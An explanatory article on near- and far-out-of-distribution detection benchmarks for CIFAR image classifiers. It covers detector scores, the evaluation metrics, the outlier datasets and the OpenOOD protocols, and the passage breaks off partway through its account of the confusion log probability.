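# Near and far out-of-distribution benchmarks for CIFAR image classifiers

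## What does an out-of-distribution benchmark for an image classifier measure?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying pictures that show none of the classes in an image classifier's training data. For example, a classifier trained on ten classes, including airplanes, cats and trucks, has no label for an apple. It still gives a picture of an apple one of its ten labels, sometimes assigning that label a high probability. An OOD detector is an additional rule that uses the classifier's output or internal activations to flag such pictures, so that a person or another program can treat the label with caution.

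Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks that pair an in-distribution (ID) set, the dataset that supplied the training classes, with an outlier set (or OOD set), a collection of images that belong to none of those classes. Each combination of one ID set and one outlier set is called a pairing, and a detector's score on a pairing measures how well it separates the ID test images from the outliers. In much of this research, the ID set is CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes respectively. Each contains 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all colour photographs of just 32 by 32 pixels. The outlier sets range from photographs of other objects, called near-OOD, to house numbers and surface textures, called far-OOD.

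### Why a classifier always names one of its classes

Most machine-learning models rest on what Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) call the closed-world assumption in *OpenOOD*, the paper behind a widely used benchmark suite of the same name: every test image comes from the same distribution as the training images. The assumption sits in the last step of the classifier. For an image x the network computes one raw number per class, the logit z, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

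$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The sum in the denominator includes only the training classes, so their probabilities always add up to 1. This leaves no probability for "none of these", and the classifier picks the class with the largest logit as the label.

A ten-class classifier seldom gives an unfamiliar image a probability of 10% for each class, though in principle it could. The exponential in the softmax grows fast, so a modest lead in one logit becomes a large lead in probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found that a classifier of handwritten digits, when given random noise, assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

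### From an image to a score

A detector assigns each image a score S(x) and compares it with a threshold λ. Here, a higher score means the image is more unfamiliar. If S(x) ≥ λ, the detector flags the image as OOD; otherwise it accepts the image as ID. Detectors differ in how they compute S. λ is chosen separately, based on how many false alarms the user can tolerate.

The simplest detector in common use, from Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the winning class:

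$$\mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_k \, p(k \mid x)$$

A high MSP indicates a familiar image, so the unfamiliarity score is S(x) = 1 − MSP(x).

For example, a classifier with the classes cat, dog and truck might give one photograph the logits 6, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 403.4, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 407.1, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 403.4/407.1, or 0.99, for cat. If a second photograph has logits 2, 1.5 and 1, the exponentials are about 7.4, 4.5 and 2.7, which add up to 14.6, and the MSP is only 0.51, again for cat. The scores S, which are one minus the MSP, are 0.01 and 0.49, so a threshold of 0.3 flags only the second photograph. If that photograph's cat logit were 4 instead of 2, with the other logits unchanged, its MSP would be 0.88 and the detector would not flag it.

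Detection works despite the 91% on noise because it needs only a difference between the two groups, even if the probabilities are too high for both. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave photographs of scenes an average MSP of 72%, which is far too high as a measure of confidence. Yet in about 95% of random pairs of one CIFAR-10 test image and one scene, the CIFAR-10 image had the higher MSP. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, pure noise had a higher average MSP (77%) than real scenes (56%) and was slightly harder to detect, so images that look less like photographs are not always easier to detect.

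MSP also falls for familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. In the same experiments, correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images had a higher MSP than misclassified ones in 93% of pairs. An OOD benchmark still counts a misclassified cat as ID, so it treats flagging the image as a detector error, although a user might want the warning. The standard CIFAR-100 classifiers in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the second version of the suite, misclassify 23% of test images, compared with 5% for the CIFAR-10 classifiers.

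*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) described MSP as a general-purpose baseline that later methods do not easily beat. The OpenOOD v1.5 results support this for CIFAR-10, where only four of nineteen other detectors that work on an already trained classifier did better than MSP on the near-OOD sets.

Several of those competitors recur in the literature on CIFAR. The maximum logit detector uses the largest logit without applying the softmax. The energy score combines all the logits into one number, the negative logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. ODIN divides the logits by a constant (a "temperature") before the softmax and slightly alters the input image to raise the winning probability. Three more detectors use features, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its logits. The Mahalanobis detector fits a Gaussian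 distribution to the training features of each class and measures how far an image lies from the closest class centre, relative to the spread of the data. The nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from an image's features to those of the most similar training images. ViM combines the logits with the size of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. Outlier exposure changes the training by also teaching the classifier to give flat probabilities to a supply of outlier images.

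### A new animal and a blurred dog

CIFAR-10 has a class for dogs but none for elephants. A sharp photograph of an elephant, the same size and style as the CIFAR photographs, is an example of semantic shift, because what the image shows has changed. A blurred photograph of a dog is an example of covariate shift, because the image looks different but its class is the same. The usual definition of OOD for classifiers depends only on the label. Zhang and colleagues write the set of training classes as Y<sub>ID</sub> and count an image as OOD exactly when its true class is outside that set, so the elephant is OOD and the blurred dog is not.

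Researchers disagree about whether a detector should accept the dog. Zhang and colleagues argue that it should, because a person sorting pictures would still call it a dog, and because a detector that rejects every degraded image cancels the benefit of a classifier that can handle them. They tested detectors in a "full-spectrum" setting, which counts corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of known classes as ID. On ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes, separation from near-OOD images fell by more than ten percentage points for most detectors. The supplement to *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) describes an alternative framework in which the detector should reject covariate-shifted images much as it rejects new classes, so flagging the dog is correct there but an error in the full-spectrum setting. This view also has some merit, since a classifier may well mislabel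 a badly blurred dog.

OpenOOD runs its full-spectrum tests only on ImageNet. Its CIFAR pairings use ordinary test photographs as the ID images, so a detector that would reject every blurred photograph of a dog is not penalized for it. According to Yang and colleagues, near-OOD sets differ from the ID set only in meaning, while far-OOD sets also differ plainly in appearance, and either difference can raise a detector's score.

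### How a benchmark produces its numbers

For each CIFAR set, Zhang and colleagues train ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, from scratch three times and report the average results. They adjust a detector's settings using 1,000 of the 10,000 ID test images and 1,000 outlier images from 20 categories that do not occur among the test outliers. They keep the other 9,000 ID images for the final test. Separating the outlier categories avoids a flaw in earlier work, in which some researchers tuned or even trained their detectors on the same outliers they reported results for. Outlier sets also varied widely across the more than 100 papers that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, which made published scores hard to compare.

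In theory, a detector should minimise the open space risk, which is the proportion of outliers it accepts divided by the sum of that proportion and the proportion of ID images it accepts. On its own this is a poor guide, because a detector can bring the risk to zero by rejecting nearly all images, including ID ones. In practice, researchers report three other measures that account for both accepted outliers and rejected ID images.

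Ten made-up scores, five for each side, are enough to show how the measures work.

| Side | Unfamiliarity scores S(x) |
|---|---|
| ID images | 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 |
| Outliers | 0.20, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90 |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate (the share of positives that a threshold catches) against the false positive rate (the share of negatives that it catches by mistake) as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a random outlier has a higher unfamiliarity score than a random ID image, so we can calculate it for a short list by counting pairs. The outlier at 0.20 exceeds three of the five ID scores, those at 0.45 and 0.55 exceed four each, and those at 0.70 and 0.90 exceed all five. The outlier therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%. Guessing gives 50%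 and perfect separation gives 100%.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by ten would leave it at 84%, but a threshold of 0.3 would then flag nothing. A high AUROC therefore indicates that good thresholds exist, but it does not give their values.

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, also depends on how many ID images and outliers there are. With outliers as the positives, precision is the share of flagged images that are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags. At a threshold of 0.20, the detector flags seven of the ten images, five of them outliers, so recall is 100% and precision is 5/7, or 71%. If there were fifty ID images instead of five, with the same mix of scores, the detector would flag twenty of them along with the five outliers. Precision would drop to 20%, but the AUROC would not change.

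A random detector has an AUPR roughly equal to the share of positives in the test, so an AUPR is hard to interpret without knowing that share. For CIFAR-10 against scenes, Hendrycks and Gimpel reported two AUPRs for the same detector and images: 89% with ID images as positives, where chance gave 33%, and 97% with outliers as positives, where chance gave 67%. Chance also varies between outlier sets. OpenOOD v1.5 tests its 9,000 CIFAR-10 images against 5,640 photographs of textures and, separately, against roughly 35,000 photographs of scenes. With outliers as positives, chance is about 39% for textures and about 80% for scenes, so an AUPR of 80% would be fairly good on textures but no better than guessing on scenes.

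### Two meanings of FPR@95

The third measure, FPR@95, is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate reaches 95%. Lower is better. Unlike AUROC, it describes a single threshold and depends on whether in-distribution or out-of-distribution images count as positive. Both conventions are in use.

Suppose ID images are the positives. The threshold must then accept 95% of them, which with five images means all five, so it lies just above 0.60. Three of the five outliers, at 0.20, 0.45 and 0.55, fall below it and are accepted as ID. FPR@95 is the share of outliers accepted this way, here 3/5, or 60%.

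When outliers are the positives, the threshold must be at most 0.20 to flag all five of them. At 0.20, it also flags the ID images with scores of 0.30 and 0.60. FPR@95, the share of ID images wrongly flagged as outliers, is therefore 2/5, or 40%.

A few very odd photographs in the ID set can worsen the result under the first version, while a few outliers that closely resemble the training classes can worsen it under the second. For example, if the most unusual ID image scored 0.95 instead of 0.60, the first version would rise from 60% to 100%, because no threshold could accept that image and still reject any outlier. The second version would stay at 40%, and the AUROC would fall to 76%.

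The two choices of positive class also differ in what a user needs to set the threshold. With ID images as positives, the threshold depends only on the ID images, so a user can set it before seeing any outliers, and for a given classifier and detector it is the same for every outlier set. With outliers as positives, the threshold depends on the outlier set, so false-alarm rates for house numbers and for textures are measured at different thresholds on the same detector.

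The two OpenOOD papers use opposite conventions for which class is positive. Yang and colleagues, writing in 2022, treat ID images as positive for all three measures. Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as positive, citing general machine-learning practice, in which the anomaly is the thing to be found. The evaluation code of detectors, a Python library, follows the 2022 convention for FPR@95, labeling ID images 1 and outliers 0, but reports AUPR both ways. FPR@95 figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same positive class. If a paper doesn't state the class, readers can't tell whether its errors are missed outliers or false alarms.

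## Which outlier sets are paired with CIFAR, and what is in them?

The standard list of outlier sets for CIFAR comes from OpenOOD v1.5. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which mostly show single objects and animals. The far-OOD sets are MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), Textures (surface patterns) and Places365 (scenes). For a CIFAR-100 classifier, CIFAR-10 replaces CIFAR-100 and the other five sets stay the same. All of these datasets were created to train and test classifiers rather than OOD detectors, so their images differ in size, colour and sharpness as well as in content.

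### Photographs of objects

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million colour pictures that Torralba, Fergus and Freeman described in *80 Million Tiny Images* (2008). They searched the web for tens of thousands of nouns and stored the results at 32 by 32 pixels. A CIFAR image therefore has 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. The creators withdrew Tiny Images in 2020 because it contained offensive labels and pictures, but researchers still use both CIFAR sets.

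The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, with 5,000 training and 1,000 test images each. CIFAR-100 has narrower classes in twenty groups of five, with 500 training and 100 test images per class. Most classes are animals, plants and objects, but one group consists of landscapes (cloud, forest, mountain, plain and sea) and another of large structures such as bridges and skyscrapers.

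CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no classes in common, though some are similar. CIFAR-10 has one class for cars and another for large trucks, but neither includes pickup trucks, which have their own class in CIFAR-100. A detector on a CIFAR-10 classifier should therefore accept cars and large trucks but flag pickups. It can't rely much on differences in image quality because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, both sets come from Tiny Images and so have minimal covariate shift between them.

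Tiny ImageNet, which Le and Yang described in a 2015 report for a Stanford course, contains 64-by-64-pixel colour images from 200 of ImageNet's thousand classes. Each class has 500 training images and 50 test images, for a test set of 10,000. Some of the classes are subcategories of CIFAR classes. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, list three kinds of cat and six breeds of dog, including the Chihuahua and the golden retriever. A benchmark has to remove such pictures from the outlier set, since a CIFAR-10 classifier has a correct label for them.

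### Digits, textures and scenes

SVHN shows house numbers from Google Street View. Netzer and colleagues published it in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011), in two formats. One has whole house numbers at varying resolutions, with a box around each digit. The other, which OOD benchmarks use, has a separate 32 by 32 colour crop for each digit. The creators widened each box into a square before resizing it, to keep the digit's proportions. The square often includes part of a neighbouring digit, so an image labelled 3 may also show the edge of a 7. This format has 73,257 training images and 26,032 test images.

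MNIST also contains digits, but they are handwritten in white on a black background. It has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels with one brightness value per pixel instead of three colour values. MNIST images differ from CIFAR images in nearly every visual respect. The house-number images are closer to CIFAR because they are colour photographs taken outdoors, like many CIFAR pictures.

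Textures contains 5,640 colour photographs that Cimpoi and colleagues collected for *Describing Textures in the Wild* (2014). There are 120 for each of 47 adjectives, such as "banded", "bubbly" and "zigzagged". Each photograph is between 300 and 640 pixels on a side, and the pattern fills most of the frame. Benchmarks for CIFAR classifiers use all 5,640, including those meant for training texture classifiers, because a network trained only on CIFAR was not trained on any of them.

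Places365, from Zhou and colleagues (2017), contains photographs of 365 kinds of place, from airfields to kitchens. Its training set has about 1.8 million images. OOD benchmarks use a held-out set of 36,500 images, an average of 100 per kind.

Many papers before OpenOOD use two older scene sets, LSUN and iSUN. LSUN has 10,000 test images covering ten kinds of scene, including bedrooms, bridges, classrooms and restaurants. iSUN is a set of scene photographs collected to study where people look in a picture. The version common in OOD research has 8,925 images.

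### Bringing every image to 32 by 32 pixels

A CIFAR classifier takes images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so most outlier sets need conversion. The usual procedure scales each picture until its shorter side is 32 pixels long, then crops it to the central square. For example, a texture photograph of 640 by 480 pixels shrinks by a factor of 15 to about 43 by 32, and cropping then removes about five columns from each side, or a quarter of the picture. Each remaining pixel represents a block of 15 by 15 original pixels, so fine grain in fabric or stone can disappear, while coarse stripes survive.

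The same procedure only halves each side of a Tiny ImageNet image, so each block of four pixels becomes one. The software enlarges MNIST images from 784 pixels to 1,024 by interpolation and copies each pixel's brightness value into all three colour channels. SVHN needs no conversion.

| Dataset | Content | Images available for testing | Size and colour as published | Step to 32 by 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
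| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 10,000 | 32 by 32, colour | None |
| CIFAR-100 | Animals, plants, objects, some landscapes, 100 classes | 10,000 | 32 by 32, colour | None |
| Tiny ImageNet | Animals and objects, 200 classes | 10,000 | 64 by 64, colour | Shrink by half |
| SVHN | House-number digits | 26,032 | 32 by 32 crops, colour | None |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10,000 | 28 by 28, grey | Enlarge, copy grey into three channels |
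| Textures | Surface patterns, 47 categories | 5,640 | 300 to 640 pixels a side, colour | Shrink, cut out the centre |
| Places365 | Scenes, 365 categories | 36,500 | Large photographs, colour | Shrink, cut out the centre |
| LSUN | Scenes, 10 categories | 10,000 | Large photographs, colour | Shrink, or cut out a small patch |
| iSUN | Scenes | 8,925 | Large photographs, colour | Shrink |

For LSUN, the last step in the table can be done in two ways. Shrinking the image keeps the whole bedroom but at very low resolution. Cropping a 32 by 32 pixel patch keeps the original sharpness but may show only a piece of wall. The resized version is called LSUN-R and the cropped version LSUN-C. Tiny ImageNet also exists in both versions.

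The choice of resizing software also matters, because different methods leave different traces in the pixels, and a detector can respond to those instead of the content. Two papers' results on "Textures" may come from files that differ in every pixel. When Yang and colleagues introduced OpenOOD, they named differences in image preprocessing as one of the obstacles to fair comparison.

### How the pairings became customary

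In 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their CIFAR classifiers on only two kinds of outliers, scenes from the SUN database and random noise. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), the paper that introduced ODIN, Liang, Li and Srikant used cropped and resized versions of both Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, together with iSUN and noise. They also released the converted image files, so later researchers could download them instead of making their own.

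*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) added SVHN to the list. It proposed the Mahalanobis detector and tested it on CIFAR, with SVHN and the resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN as outliers. It also tested the detector with SVHN as the ID set and CIFAR-10 among the outliers.

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) added Textures, Places365 and the other CIFAR set, which are all on today's list. It also added synthetic images such as coloured blobs, and kept SVHN and LSUN. For training outliers, it used Tiny Images without the pictures that also occur in CIFAR.

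Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) then used six sets in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*: Textures, SVHN, Places365, LSUN-C, LSUN-R and iSUN. Many later papers adopted this list. Four of the six sets show scenes and none consists of object photographs, so a method could score well without being tested on unfamiliar animals. Zhang and colleagues similarly observe that most outlier sets in the literature would fall into their far-OOD group.

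In 2021, Yang and colleagues restored the other CIFAR set and Tiny ImageNet, alongside Textures, SVHN, LSUN and Places365. In 2022, OpenOOD v1 divided the sets into near and far groups. By then, scores on some older benchmarks were above 99%, and Yang and colleagues saw little value in a further rise from 99.2% to 99.4%. Zhang and colleagues first reported on OpenOOD v1.5 in June 2023 and revised the report several times up to December 2024.

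The table shows the changes from one benchmark to the next. "Other CIFAR" means CIFAR-100 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and CIFAR-10 for a CIFAR-100 classifier.

| Benchmark | Added | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016 | SUN scenes, noise | (starting point) |
| Liang and colleagues, 2017 | Tiny ImageNet and LSUN (both cropped and resized), iSUN | SUN |
| Lee and colleagues, 2018 | SVHN | Cropped versions, iSUN, noise |
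| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2018 | Other CIFAR, Textures, Places365, noise and synthetic patterns | Tiny ImageNet |
| Liu and colleagues, 2020 | iSUN, LSUN in two versions | Other CIFAR, noise and synthetic patterns |
| Yang and colleagues, 2021 | Other CIFAR, Tiny ImageNet | iSUN, second version of LSUN |
| OpenOOD v1, 2022 | MNIST, FashionMNIST | SVHN, LSUN |
| OpenOOD v1.5, 2023 | SVHN | FashionMNIST |

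Zhang and colleagues exclude the ODIN paper's resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet files because the images contain obvious artifacts that make detection trivial. They note that the evaluation library PyTorch-OOD still included both in May 2023. OpenOOD keeps Tiny ImageNet as a source but does not use the ODIN files.

Open-set recognition, a separate line of research, avoids the problem of mixed sources by splitting a single dataset. For example, a network learns six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and pictures of the remaining four serve as outliers. The training images and the outliers then have the same image size, camera and resizing. OpenOOD v1 included this test and a similar one that splits CIFAR-100 into two sets of fifty classes. Zhang and colleagues accept that such splits suit the study of near-OOD detection but object that they leave too few classes to represent realistic problems. Pairing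 all of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 keeps the common source and all ten training classes.

### Taking out pictures of known classes

For their 2021 benchmark, Yang and colleagues searched the outlier sets for pictures that show a CIFAR class. They first picked out whole categories, such as the Chihuahuas in Tiny ImageNet. Because a photograph has only one label but may show several things, they then searched the remaining categories for individual pictures that contain a CIFAR object despite an unrelated label.

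| Outlier set | Images searched | Show a CIFAR-10 class | Show a CIFAR-100 class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 10,000 | 1,207 | 2,502 |
| LSUN | 10,000 | 2 | 2,429 |
| Places365 | 36,500 | 1,305 | 2,727 |

They found nothing to remove from SVHN or Textures. The jump from 2 to 2,429 for LSUN probably comes from overlap between its classes and those of CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 includes beds, chairs, couches, tables and bridges, and LSUN includes bedrooms, living rooms, dining rooms and bridges.

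The 2021 benchmark moved these pictures to the in-distribution (ID) side, so flagging one as an outlier counts as an error. OpenOOD removes them instead, so its CIFAR-10 test excludes, for example, a golden retriever from Tiny ImageNet.

For CIFAR-10, the v1 paper repeats the figure of 1,207 deleted Tiny ImageNet pictures, while the v1.5 paper gives 1,203, a difference too small to matter.

It is unclear how many Places365 images the benchmark removes for CIFAR-100. The v1 paper reports 1,305 deletions, which is the number for CIFAR-10, and the v1.5 paper describes the far-OOD group as the same for both ID sets. If the benchmark deletes only those 1,305, at least 1,422 of the 2,727 images that show a CIFAR-100 class remain among roughly 35,200 outliers, or about 4%. The papers may just be loosely worded. The image lists distributed with the code determine which images a detector sees, so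 counting their entries would give the exact number.

### The protocol of OpenOOD v1.5

The Zhang and colleagues protocol gives each image one role only. For CIFAR-10 the roles are as follows.

| Role | Images |
|---|---|
| Train the classifier | 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images |
| Tune the detector, ID side | 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images |
| Tune the detector, OOD side | 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 categories |
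| Final test, ID side | The other 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images |
| Final test, near-OOD | CIFAR-100; Tiny ImageNet without the 20 tuning categories and the pictures of CIFAR-10 classes |
| Final test, far-OOD | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 without the 1,305 pictures of CIFAR-10 classes |
| Train with outliers (only for methods that need them) | TIN-597, a subset of ImageNet with 597 classes |

After both deductions, about 7,800 of the 10,000 Tiny ImageNet images remain for the final test. The CIFAR-100 protocol has the same structure, with the two CIFAR sets swapped.

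Each ResNet-18 trains for 100 passes over the training images. The tuning images are used to choose its best saved version and the detector settings with the highest AUROC. The final test gives six AUROCs, one per pairing. The near-OOD score is the unweighted average of two of these, and the far-OOD score is the unweighted average of the other four, so Textures counts as much as Places365 despite having about a sixth as many images. Three networks give 18 AUROCs per detector, and the paper reports a standard deviation with each average.

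The tuning outliers share no category with the test outliers, but they are all object photographs from Tiny ImageNet. One of the near-OOD sets has the same source and was also reduced from 64 to 32 pixels. The tuning outliers include no digits, textures or scenes. Tuned settings, such as those of ODIN, will therefore suit near-OOD images better than house numbers. MSP is unaffected because it has no settings.

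TIN-597 replaces the training outliers from v1, which gave outlier exposure and similar methods the whole Tiny ImageNet training set. That set had the same categories as the near-OOD test, so the network could learn in advance what it would later have to flag. Zhang and colleagues write that this turned the task into ordinary supervised classification. To build TIN-597, they started with the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to remove 203 related to CIFAR.

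The old outlier training set had a second fault, with the opposite effect. It still contained cats and dogs, so outlier exposure trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to give low-confidence predictions on two of its own classes. In v1, the method's near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 76.4%, compared with 86.9% for plain MSP. In v1.5 it was 94.8%, compared with 88.0% for MSP. Other parts of the training and tuning also changed between versions, so the cleaner outlier set may not explain the whole gain. Even so, the v1 results are a poor guide to how well this family of methods can perform.

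### FashionMNIST or SVHN in version 1

FashionMNIST is a set of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale pictures of clothing, made as a harder substitute for MNIST. The OpenOOD v1 paper lists MNIST, FashionMNIST, Textures and Places365 as the far-OOD group for both CIFAR sets. In that paper, SVHN is an outlier set only for ImageNet. The NeurIPS version by Yang and colleagues has the same CIFAR list. The v1.5 paper and the OpenOOD (2022) project page list SVHN instead of FashionMNIST.

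In comparing the two versions, Zhang and colleagues mention "necessary changes for fairness and usefulness" and refer readers to a change log, but they do not discuss or explain this replacement. The scores are also not enough to date it. The nearest-neighbour detector's far-OOD averages are nearly the same in both papers (92.8% and 93.0% on CIFAR-10, 82.2% and 82.4% on CIFAR-100), while ODIN's averages on CIFAR-10 differ more (81.9% and 88.0%). Because v1.5 used new networks and new tuning, either pattern could arise with or without a change of outlier set.

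Far-OOD averages from v1 and v1.5 are best treated as results from different tests. According to the papers' lists, half of the v1 group consists of greyscale images enlarged from 28 pixels, while in v1.5 only MNIST does. The near-OOD groups come from the same two sources in both versions, but v1.5 sets aside 20 Tiny ImageNet categories for tuning.

### Use in 2026

The v1.5 groups remain in use. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the OpenOOD framework to test a new detector with ResNet-18 classifiers on both CIFAR sets, averaging over three runs. Their near-OOD sets show objects, and their four far-OOD sets, which include SVHN, show digits, textures and scenes. Their plots of results for individual CIFAR images use Tiny ImageNet as the near-OOD example and SVHN as the far-OOD example.

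## What makes an outlier set near or far, and can the distance be measured?

Researchers label outlier sets near or far by at least three criteria: how close the new classes are in meaning to the training classes, whether the images also look different, and how poorly detectors do on them. The criteria agree for many pairings of training and outlier sets but disagree for others, including some of the standard ones for CIFAR. The confusion log probability, a measure from 2020, instead scores each outlier class, and by this score CIFAR-100 and Places365 each contain both near and far classes.

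### Meaning, appearance and difficulty

OpenOOD v1.5 groups outlier sets for CIFAR mainly by class meaning. Zhang and colleagues put CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in the near group because their images show specific objects, such as bottles and apples, as CIFAR-10 images do. They put digits, textures and scenes in the far group because these differ from CIFAR both in meaning and in low-level statistics, which are simple pixel properties such as colour and contrast. The paper sets no rule for how close two classes must be to count as near. An apple has little in common with a truck or a frog, but it counts as near mainly because all three are single objects.

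In the first OpenOOD paper, Yang and colleagues separate near from far sets by covariate shift, which is obvious in far sets and absent from near ones. Their groups for MNIST show that this criterion can differ greatly from closeness in meaning. FashionMNIST is near-OOD for a digit classifier because its pictures of clothing have a similar background style. The colour photographs in CIFAR-10 are far-OOD, although the animals and vehicles they show are no further in meaning from digits than clothing is.

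The two criteria can also conflict for a CIFAR-10 classifier. A pencil drawing of a leopard is close in meaning to the cat class, but it is far under Yang and colleagues' definition because of its covariate shift. A CIFAR-100 photograph of an orange has no counterpart in CIFAR-10, but it is near under that definition because it comes from the same source as the training images.

For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues used a third criterion, observed difficulty. They considered closeness of meaning too ambiguous for a thousand varied classes, so they looked at how well detectors did on each outlier set and called the hard sets near and the easy ones far. As a result, the two versions group some datasets differently. The v1 paper counts only Textures, MNIST and SVHN as far-OOD for ImageNet, while v1.5 also counts iNaturalist (plants and animals) and OpenImage-O (varied photographs).

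If a benchmark sorts outlier sets into near and far by how hard they are to detect, the near sets will be harder by definition. Suppose detectors average AUROCs of 70%, 75%, 85%, 88% and 92% on five outlier sets, and a benchmark calls the first two near. The near average is then 72.5% and the far average is 88.3%. The near average would be lower even if the five sets differed only by chance, so the direction of the gap is not evidence that closeness of meaning makes detection hard. Zhang and colleagues point out that the gap on ImageNet is often large. That size is informative because sorting guarantees only the gap's direction.

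The claim that near sets are harder to detect than far sets can be tested with detectors or classifiers that played no part in sorting them, and it does not always hold. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compares a new detector, PRISM, with 22 others. On the paper's 50-layer ImageNet classifier, the maximum logit detector did slightly better on NINCO, a near set of hand-checked photographs (AUROC 72.9%), than on Textures, a far set (71.4%).

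### The standard CIFAR sets on each criterion

The table compares four of the OpenOOD v1.5 outlier sets on each criterion, with CIFAR-10 as the ID set. The last column ranks them by MSP's AUROC in Krumpl and colleagues' PRISM experiments.

| Outlier set | Class meaning | Covariate shift | Observed difficulty with MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | Near: objects and animals | Some: different source, shrunk from 64 pixels | Hardest of the four |
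| Places365 | Mixed: scenes, some with vehicles or animals | Considerable: wide views, shrunk from large photographs | Almost level with Tiny ImageNet |
| Textures | Unclear: patterns rather than things | Strong: surfaces that fill the frame | Third |
| SVHN | Far: digits | Strong: close crops of signs, though in colour and at CIFAR size | Easiest of the four |

The four AUROCs lie within 2.5 percentage points of each other, so observed difficulty doesn't clearly divide the datasets into near and far. Difficulty also depends on the ID set. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, MSP separates Tiny ImageNet from the ID images better than it separates the other three datasets, so a benchmark that sorted by difficulty would put Tiny ImageNet in the far group.

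Tiny ImageNet does not quite fit the covariate-shift definition either, because it comes from a different source than the CIFAR sets and went through an extra resizing step.

Places365 is a difficult outlier set because its scenes can contain almost anything, including objects from the training classes. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), which introduces a dataset from an industrial sorting machine, uses the term categorical contamination when an outlier class overlaps a training class, and incidental contamination when an object from a training class happens to appear in an outlier image.

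Places365 can contain both in-distribution (ID) images and near outliers. An airfield photograph may show an airplane, which is a CIFAR-10 class. Forests and mountains are CIFAR-100 classes, so a forest scene's label makes it ID for a CIFAR-100 classifier, whether the dataset is grouped as near or far. OpenOOD removes the scenes that show CIFAR-10 classes, but the remaining ones are not equally far. For example, a street with a bus is a valid outlier for CIFAR-10, but the bus is about as close to the truck class as anything in the near group.

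Textures is hard to classify as near or far because its categories are adjectives. "Striped" describes an object's surface without naming the object, so a striped photograph can closely resemble one training class and look nothing like another. Among the outliers that PRISM accepted most confidently on ImageNet, Krumpl and colleagues found striped textures that the detector matched to zebras and freckled ones that it matched to bananas.

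### How the confusion log probability works

Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that the choice of outlier set is subjective, so researchers should measure how similar it is to the ID set. They call an outlier set near if it is meaningfully similar to the ID set and far if it is unrelated. They expect near outliers to be more common in practice. For example, a system that detects diseases in medical images will see unusual combinations of diseases more often than the output of a completely broken sensor.

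Two earlier measures of this distance have been found inadequate. Openness compares the number of training classes with the number of test classes, so it doesn't account for what the classes look like. The maximum mean discrepancy compares the two sets of images statistically, but when it is based on distances between raw pixels, only nearly identical images count as similar.

The confusion log probability (CLP) measures how often a classifier confuses outliers with in-distribution images when it is trained on both. Winkens and colleagues combined CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, Places365 and random noise into one training set. Each class kept its own label and noise counted as a single class, which gave 10 + 100 + 10 + 365 + 1 = 486 labels. They trained five 34-layer networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and sampled training images from every class with equal probability.

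For a test image x, let p<sub>j</sub>(k | x) be the probability that network j gives to class k. Averaging over the N networks gives

$$c_k(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j(k \mid x)$$

The next step is to add these averages over the ID classes C<sub>in</sub>. The sum is the probability that the networks together give to the image being ID. The CLP of a set D of outlier test images is the logarithm of the mean of this sum:

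$$\mathrm{CLP}(D) = \log\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\ \sum_{k \in C_{\mathrm{in}}} c_k(x)\right)$$

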